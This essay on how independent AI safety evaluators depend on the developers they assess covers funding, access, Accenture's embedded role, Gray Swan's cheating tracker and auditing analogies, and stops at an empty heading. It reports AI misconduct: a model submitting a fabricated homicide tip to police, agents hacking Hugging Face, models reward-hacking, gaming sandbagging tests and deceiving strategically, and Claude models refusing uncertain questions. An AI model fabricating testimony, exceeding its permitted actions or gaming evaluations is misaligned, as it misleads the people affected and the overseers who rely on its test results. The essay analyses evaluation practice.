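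Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. This could happen because its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the false tip could still have done harm.

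Some claims in the October report deserve more trust than others. Anthropic had little reason to invent the incidents, and the police confirmed the one involving them, so readers can be confident that the incidents happened. But Anthropic had an interest in saying that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic did not name the other organisations, partly because some had asked it not to. Outsiders therefore can't ask most of the affected organisations whether the impact was minimal. The White House said that the activity had stopped, but it was repeating what Anthropic had told it.

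The Philadelphia case only partly supports the claim of minimal impact. The police department had marked the tip as spam, and it found no unauthorised access to its systems. But it considered it serious that an AI system had presented made-up information as a witness's. The model sent the tip on July 18 and Anthropic found it on September 28, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

The report also can't show how many incidents the company missed. In a separate account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. That finding covers only evaluations run inside the tooling, so it is compatible with the actions on live websites. A reader who overlooked this restriction could easily think the company had found no unintended contact with outside systems.

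Anthropic also had less choice about disclosing the problem than a company that publishes a failed trial it could have kept secret. OpenAI's admission had already drawn attention to the problem, and once Anthropic had told the affected agencies, they might have made it public themselves. The Philadelphia police issued their own statement that day. Anthropic still deserves some credit for searching the transcripts and notifying the agencies. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which Search Engine Journal describes as an extension of an earlier restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. These changes should prevent similar accidents, though models may also find it easier to recognise that they are being tested when they have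 no live internet access.

### When two developers tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's public models. A rival has little reason to hide a competitor's faults, so the exercise removed one source of bias. But each company had a reason to make the other's models look worse, as drug companies did in the head-to-head antipsychotic trials.

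The results do not suggest that this happened much. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Techzine reports that o3 was the most robust. The other three OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, but they too sometimes flattered users and confirmed their delusions. They also refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Whether it is better to refuse or to risk a wrong answer depends partly on what a company wants its product to do, so two honest developers could score the same behaviour differently.

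Much of the control over the tests had only moved from one developer to the other. Anthropic chose which OpenAI models to include and mostly used its own internal tools with little modification. Those tools didn't work well with the interface for o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, so Anthropic left it out. This looks like a practical decision, but it meant that o3-pro's behavior wasn't tested in the exercise. Testers may also be worse at drawing out what a rival's model can do than what their own can do, because they have less practice with it. In a test of dangerous abilities, that would make the rival's model look safer than it is.

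Both companies relaxed some of their external safety filters so that the tests could run. The results therefore show more about the models than about the products people used. Both companies also stressed that the scenarios were artificial. The tests covered models that were already on sale, so they could not have delayed those models' release.

OpenAI and Anthropic were rivals, but both had an interest in showing that the industry could examine itself. Neither found a seriously misaligned model. That finding would be more convincing if someone with no AI product to sell had repeated the tests, particularly because each company needed the other's permission to run them with relaxed filters. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests.

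## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

Third-party evaluators have no rival model to sell, but most need something from the developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. The developer may pay for the evaluation or control access to the models and records the evaluator wants to examine. The evaluator may have other business with the developer, such as selling services built on its models. Its staff and donors may have personal ties to the developer, such as past employment there or shares in it.

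Each kind of dependence can affect the result differently. A developer that pays for an evaluation can hire somebody else next time, and one that controls access can allow a week of testing instead of a month. An evaluator that has other business with the developer can see that a harsh report might put that business at risk, even if nobody threatens it. Personal ties can matter even if the developer does nothing, because people may find a former colleague's explanations easier to believe. An evaluator can be free of one kind of dependence and heavily exposed to another, and readers can't tell which from the word "independent".

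### Access without payment

METR, a nonprofit in California, tests what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. These are a gift in kind, like free drugs for a hospital's trial, and METR doesn't say what they are worth.

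METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens, since El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it raised $71 million in six months. Its dependence on developers for access is more serious, because it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, describes its first tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. METR thought evaluators should have formal commitments on access, but it had none at the time. An evaluator without one has to stay on good enough terms with a developer to be invited back.

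Evaluators who get access also have to keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organisation sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, including information about its funding, its relationships with developers and its access to models. Developers would be unlikely to show outsiders an unreleased model without rules like these. But the rules also mean that METR may know things relevant to a report that its readers can't find out.

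Readers can easily account for the time a developer allows for testing if the evaluator discloses it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, disclosed that it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model. Suppose five testers each make one thorough attempt a day at a dangerous task. In four days they would make 20 attempts, and if all 20 failed, the true success rate could again be as high as about 14%. In 20 working days they could make 100 attempts, and if all of those failed, the limit would fall to about 3%. OpenAI could test on a much larger scale itself. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with an earlier model.

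OpenAI may have had a good reason for the short test, such as a late change to the model. Because SecureBio disclosed the lack of time, readers can correct for it without guessing at anyone's motives.

METR depends on developers for access, but it has still published findings they would probably have preferred not to see. Forkast reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated. METR also estimated that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, awkwardly close to the company's threshold of 2. METR had something to lose by publishing these findings, so its dependence on the developers is no reason to doubt the results. When METR publishes a reassuring finding, a reader has more reason to ask how long it had for the evaluation, which version it tested and whether the developer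 could object to the text.

### Former colleagues and donors' shares

METR's critics focus on its personal ties. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to El Destape, METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

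Kevin Bass, a Substack author, makes a more elaborate charge in a post that drew almost five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises the post without vouching for it. The charge concerns a stake in Anthropic that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025, and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. Bass claims that this wealth helps fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these organisations support METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favourably.

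Several links in this chain are uncertain. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and that he does not benefit from them personally, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation. METR's public list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, though the list is incomplete. Even if every link were real, the funding would bias METR's findings only if METR softened them to please donors who cared more about the value of their foundation's shares than about the safety work they were paying for. The 1.9 estimate doesn't look like a finding softened for that reason.

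The facts better support a simpler worry, that donors who think AI could cause a catastrophe are likely to fund evaluators who agree with them. Holman and Bruner showed how drug companies shifted a field by funding honest cardiologists whose methods already suited them, and philanthropists could do the same to AI evaluation without meaning to. Such funding would probably lead METR to study loss of control more than other harms and to take warning signs more seriously than a sceptic would, but it gives readers little reason to expect METR to flatter Anthropic.

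### When employees talk to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company also depends on the employees who answer its questions. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records. Their report revealed more about the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour, although they called the investigation "brief". Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

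KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but had not explained what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

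OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to third-party evaluation. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they were relying mostly on public statements. METR declined to comment. Since METR needs OpenAI's cooperation for its work, its silence isn't evidence for either account.

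The dismissals could make future evaluations less informative whichever account is true. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job". If employees think doing this job could end their careers, they may answer an evaluator's exact question and volunteer nothing more. The evaluator would keep all its formal access but learn less, and nobody reading its report could tell. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would help under either account, because they would protect employees who follow them and make it easier to show that someone had broken them.

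### Paying for the evaluation

Some evaluators think developers should pay them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should be modelled on larger, established industries, and that evaluators should receive fair compensation. Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and it doesn't take grants or investments from organisations whose systems it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer can't take part in evaluating that developer.

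Evaluators have good reasons to charge a fee. It lets them hire experienced people without waiting for a donor, and readers can understand it much more easily than a chain of foundations and shares. Apollo's rule about outcomes also removes the crudest incentive to please a customer.

The rule can't remove the hope of being hired again, and a developer can get more favourable reports even if every evaluator ignores that hope. Suppose a developer can choose among five honest evaluators whose fees don't depend on their results. They would notice a serious fault in a model 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and each wrongly reports a fault in a sound model 5% of the time. A clean report from an evaluator picked at random is about 3.2 times as likely if the model is sound as if it has a serious fault (95/30). If the developer tries them all and keeps rehiring the one that reports the fewest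 faults, the ratio falls to 1.9 (95/50).

Apollo's published record gives some reassurance that developers haven't hired it only for good news. Apollo found an early version of Claude Opus 4 unusually prone to strategic deception. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, although in about 70% of the samples the model completely misjudged what the test was measuring. Neither finding would help a developer market its model. But readers can't compare Apollo with evaluators that the same developers decided not to hire.

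A developer's funding can also raise doubts about a test that nobody has shown to be faulty. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of difficult new problems written by professional mathematicians. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. When the story spread in January 2025, it emerged that some of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed for the right to tell them earlier.

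In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. The gap was too large for chance to explain, but cheating was not the only other explanation. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better set-up, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

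The public version's score of 10% is weak evidence that OpenAI did not train o3 on the answers, because if it had, the public version would probably have known many of them too. The score is stronger evidence that readers in December should not have expected the model they could buy to solve a quarter of the problems. Epoch published this lower score although OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Disclosing the funding on time would have let the mathematicians know whom they were working for and given readers reason to ask who had seen the answers, but it would not have changed either score.

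### Selling services built on the same models

The consulting firm Accenture's relationship with the developer Anthropic is more complicated, because it combines payment and access with a lot of other business. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Accenture would do so. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, question staff and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

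Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it says in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It says it is paying now because the work is important and urgent. It acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

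Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the evaluation fee. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As an illustration, if work with Claude earned Accenture $10,000 a year for each of those 30,000 people, it would bring in $300 million a year, compared with the average of $200 million a year that each company plans to invest in evaluation. A reader who asked only about the evaluation fee might therefore miss most of what Accenture stood to lose.

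On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its rewards depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the condition about other business.

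Accenture has some commercial reasons to be strict. Its clients use Claude, and they would blame Accenture for a serious fault that its evaluators missed. The agreement also lets it evaluate models for other developers, so it has other sources of work. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic can also bring in more evaluators. But Accenture's clients mostly care about faults that would disrupt their businesses. They have much less reason to complain about a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon or that speeds up AI research too much, and these are the dangers for which the public most needs an outside opinion.

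Anthropic was also discussing with METR whether METR could do part of the embedded evaluation with its own money. If METR and Accenture both examined the same safeguards, readers could compare an evaluator funded by Anthropic with one that wasn't, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Two evaluators would be far too few to measure a funding effect, but a large disagreement between them would show which findings to check more closely.

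### Gray Swan's ranking of cheating models

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a weakness in the task instead of doing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* lists three more OpenAI models after it, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has also had a prominent role in overseeing OpenAI, so a reader might reasonably wonder whether the ranking is fair.

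Even if nobody had an interest in the result, the test would be weak evidence about which of the leading models cheats least. Its 25 scenarios count equally, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come entirely from one scenario, however many times Gray Swan ran it. The test is good evidence that xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more than the leaders in tasks like these. They scored 50.9% and 62.8%, so they must have cheated in at least 13 and 16 of the scenarios, respectively.

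A low rate could also mean that a model hides its cheating well. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that training may accidentally teach models to evade monitoring. He adds that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes reduce cheating. So the result depends on how Gray Swan worded the tasks and detected cheating, as well as on the models.

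CheatBench, the Mazeika team's own test, offers a partial check. The two tests use different tasks and may have used different versions of Grok and Gemini, so the models' ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

| Model | Gray Swan's rate of cheating | CheatBench's rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests put Claude Opus 5.5 far ahead of Grok and Gemini. But IT Brew reports that Muse Spark 1.3 came second on CheatBench, at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that test cheated at least that often. CheatBench may not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so this doesn't show that Gray Swan was wrong about that model. Still, OpenAI's lead is less certain than Anthropic's good result, which appears in both tests.

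Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control over them and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. Self-funding means that the developer doesn't pay for these tests, but Gray Swan still earns money from private evaluations for AI labs and from selling automated testing and security products. The launch announcement doesn't name the labs that are customers, so a reader can't compare their scores with those of other labs.

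Nvidia, which Gray Swan does name as a partner, did badly. It helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, came last in a separate test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries 94.3% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 17% per try if the tries were independent. Nvidia's models were also among the worst for cheating, and Google's models, not OpenAI's, were best at resisting prompt injection. Someone who wanted to please Nvidia or make OpenAI look good at everything would not have published these results.

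The Nvidia result goes against Gray Swan's interests less than it seems to, though, because Gray Swan sells protection that companies have good reason to buy if they deploy easily manipulated models. It may therefore have an interest in finding models vulnerable, including a partner's. That is a reason to check whether the attacks resemble those that customers are likely to face. But a general wish to alarm customers wouldn't explain why Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worse than its rivals, so it gives no reason to doubt that finding.

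Private work could also affect the ranking without any favouritism. Gray Swan draws on its work with developers when it designs public tests, so a developer that has paid for private tests may have seen similar attacks or tasks and trained its models to handle them. A model's high rank is deserved if it learned to behave well in general, but the rank overstates how well it will behave elsewhere if it learned only to recognise Gray Swan's kind of scenario. Testing the model on new scenarios written by people who have never worked with the developer would help show which it learned.

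Kolter's tie to OpenAI is personal, and its current state is unclear from the public record. He chaired OpenAI's safety committee in 2025, when the company was changing its legal structure. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he would sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not on the board of its for-profit company. SecurityWeek reported that he would have "full observation rights" at the for-profit board's meetings. Gray Swan's announcement of the tracker, 13 months later, doesn't mention OpenAI's board, so it doesn't show whether Kolter still held the seat.

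If Kolter still held that position, he had a duty to a nonprofit that, according to the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and owns a significant share of it. He would also have been helping to oversee the safety of models that his own company, Gray Swan, was ranking. The letter's minimum conditions wouldn't clearly rule this out, because they bar AI companies from governing evaluators but don't bar an evaluator's founder from helping to govern an AI company. OpenAI's nonprofit handled a similar overlap differently when Christiano joined its board. It announced that in his other job, as a senior technical adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Gray Swan didn't say in its announcement whether Kolter had any part in choosing the scenarios or scoring OpenAI's models.

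It therefore seems reasonable to discount OpenAI's first place slightly, on top of the doubt that comes from having only 25 scenarios. Someone who wanted to favour OpenAI might have managed it by dropping one inconvenient scenario, without falsifying anything. Other researchers may be able to check how much the ranking depends on any one scenario without knowing anything about Kolter, because Gray Swan lets them reuse its results. If the results include a score for each scenario, researchers can leave out one at a time and see whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays ahead. If it always does, Kolter's seat on the board should matter very little to anyone who also trusts the scoring.

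### Whether evaluators can avoid contact

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that evaluators can't assess what they can't see, and that most people with the right skills learned them at AI companies. They are largely right. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's records to work out what its agents had done, and they learned more from those records because employees explained them. Gray Swan can rank models that are already public, but its rankings don't show how a company supervises an unreleased model or whether its staff follow its safety policy. If evaluators refused all contact with developers, they would be more independent, but the public would have less evidence.

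But the reply justifies only access and the hiring of former employees, who can sell their shares and stay out of evaluations of their old employer but can't unlearn what they know. It doesn't explain why an evaluator's owner should also sell services built on the developer's models, or why the developer should choose and pay its own evaluator. Anthropic concedes much of the point about payment when it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Apollo would presumably reply that such sources hardly exist yet, and that the realistic alternatives are donors with views of their own or no evaluation at all. This is a reasonable defence of charging fees for now, provided readers learn who paid and who chose the evaluator.

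Embedded evaluation may also create some of the ties it needs to guard against. An evaluator who spends three years in a developer's offices will make friends there, come to share some of its assumptions and perhaps want to work for it. Setting the terms of access in advance, as the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations tries to do, may limit what the developer can withhold, but it can't prevent these ties from forming.

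Christiano has a stake in this problem as an OpenAI board member, but his advice to outsiders is sensible. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Other people can repeat Gray Swan's tests on public models, so its conflicts of interest need not matter for long. But nobody outside can check what an embedded evaluator sees during training or hears from an employee. Readers have to rely most on the word of the evaluators with the deepest access, so those evaluators have the greatest need to be free of other business with the developer.

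## Rules that separate the evaluator from the company it assesses

AI developers have only recently begun to let evaluators work inside their offices, and nobody has tested whether changing who appoints and pays those evaluators makes their reports more accurate. Economists have tested this with pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

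### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

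The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

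Late in the second year, the college staff also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings met the limits, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

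These figures give a rough idea of how much a passing report was worth. If auditors made mistakes only in the factory's favour, then under the old system they passed every reading that met the limit and about 65% of those that didn't, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of the readings that exceeded the limit, and the ratio was about 7. The 7 is imprecise because few false passes remained, but a regulator could reasonably have given the new reports much more weight.

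Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Every factory in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks, and all their auditors moved to accuracy-based pay at the same time. The new fee was also well above the usual price, so auditors may have reported honestly to keep a better-paid job. The parts probably depended on each other. Without repeat checks, a factory could have bribed a centrally paid auditor. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues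 found some evidence that accuracy-based pay helped on its own, but that evidence didn't come from the experiment's randomization.

The Gujarat study doesn't show that pooled funding alone would fix AI evaluation, because the regulator also had power over the factories. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to change its behaviour.

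### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower, or issuer, often pays for the rating. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could go to another. Many top-rated packages later lost their value. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the mistakes, because many people who weren't paid by issuers also misjudged the housing market.

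Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise come closer to showing a cause. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods alone would not obviously explain this pattern, though companies that bring in more business may also be harder to rate.

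Griffin and Tang studied packages of debt rated by a single agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did. The size of the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. So it may matter which of an evaluator's staff deal with the client, as well as who pays the evaluator.

Neither study used random assignment, so both are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment. But Strobl and Xia's comparison is more specific to payment, because the Gujarat experiment also introduced repeat checks and higher fees.

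Other business with the client can create the same problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The US Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and creating a board to oversee auditors. It didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial regulator had testified in favour of such a rule. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, which helps to explain why so much of the evidence comes from one experiment.

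### Conditions for outside AI evaluators

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as an industry group, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules for their own work, but those rules restrict evaluators as well as developers.

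*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They should also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results. The standard also deals with pay that depends on the outcome, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues add that anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation.

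These conditions would make it harder for a developer to weaken an evaluation by limiting access or time, as when SecureBio had four business days to test a model. They would also remove the most obvious financial ties. But a developer could meet every condition and still keep hiring whichever evaluator found the fewest problems.

An evaluator who is free to publish can still depend on computing credits that a company could withdraw. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests. Continued access still matters in practice, because an evaluator who loses it after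 one report can't check whether the developer has fixed the problem.

The researchers' letter of September 2026 would also rule out evaluators that are owned by a leading AI company or do other significant business with one. The credit-rating research and the Enron case give some support to the rule against other business. But an evaluator could satisfy both the letter and AEF-1 and still depend on the developer for its next contract.

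Embedded evaluators also need rules about what they may see and publish. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they couldn't query the model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators get any information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unwelcome, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. These rules would limit the developer's control over access and publication, but an evaluator who hoped for another contract might still word a finding gently.

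OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about the quality of the tests. It asks evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing, which version of the model they used, what tools it had and how much they spent. It also asks them to check whether the model cheated, refused tasks, had already seen the answers or deliberately did badly. These checks can greatly change a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

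If evaluators report all this, readers have to take less on trust and can discount the result less. But the playbook doesn't discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator. It also gives OpenAI some influence over the tests, because OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its programming tool. In a test of dangerous abilities, this should make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, so it is hard to see it as self-serving. But it could favor OpenAI in a comparison with rivals, since the playbook suggests that evaluators could run every company's model through Codex, and a rival's model might do worse in a tool that OpenAI built.

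### Letting someone else choose and pay

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would take both decisions away from the developer. The law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance, and a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and may therefore have an interest in a bigger market for evaluation, but readers can judge a proposal like this on its reasoning.

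Companies in other industries already help pay for assessments without choosing the assessor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of their trials. Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and vehicle makers, and has separate committees to oversee research and review it. These examples don't show how much more accurate the assessments become.

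Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer can help even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators, the likelihood ratio of a clean report would rise from 1.9 to 3.2 if an administrator assigned evaluators at random instead of letting the developer pick. If the administrator also stopped using the two evaluators that missed the most faults, the ratio would rise to about 4.8.

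To know which evaluators miss the most, the administrator would need something like Gujarat's repeat checks. The proposed fund includes a reserve for repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. A second team could easily repeat a test on a saved version of a model, but it would be much harder to repeat what an embedded evaluator learned from watching a training run or talking to staff. Agreement between the two teams can also mislead. The college staff in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions, but two AI teams that used the same inadequate tools could both miss the same dangerous ability.

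Random assignment also works best when there are many suitable evaluators. Gujarat's auditors all took the same standard measurements, so any of them could audit any factory in the study. But an expert in biological weapons can't take over a cybersecurity test. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there are few qualified AI evaluators, and that many of them share a social circle with developers' staff and have similar views about risk. If only two organisations can do a particular test, choosing between them at random won't change much.

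The fund would leave the developer in control of the model and its records, so the proposal needs other rules on access. An arbitrator would settle disputes over information, and an evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company that withheld records would then risk getting no approval. The proposal would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. These rules wouldn't remove shared beliefs, and an administrator with strong views about AI could increase the influence of those beliefs by repeatedly choosing evaluators who agreed.

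A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, through a trust it can't revoke. The trust began with $130 million for six years, but the board needs Meta to add money to continue.

### Licences and assurance levels

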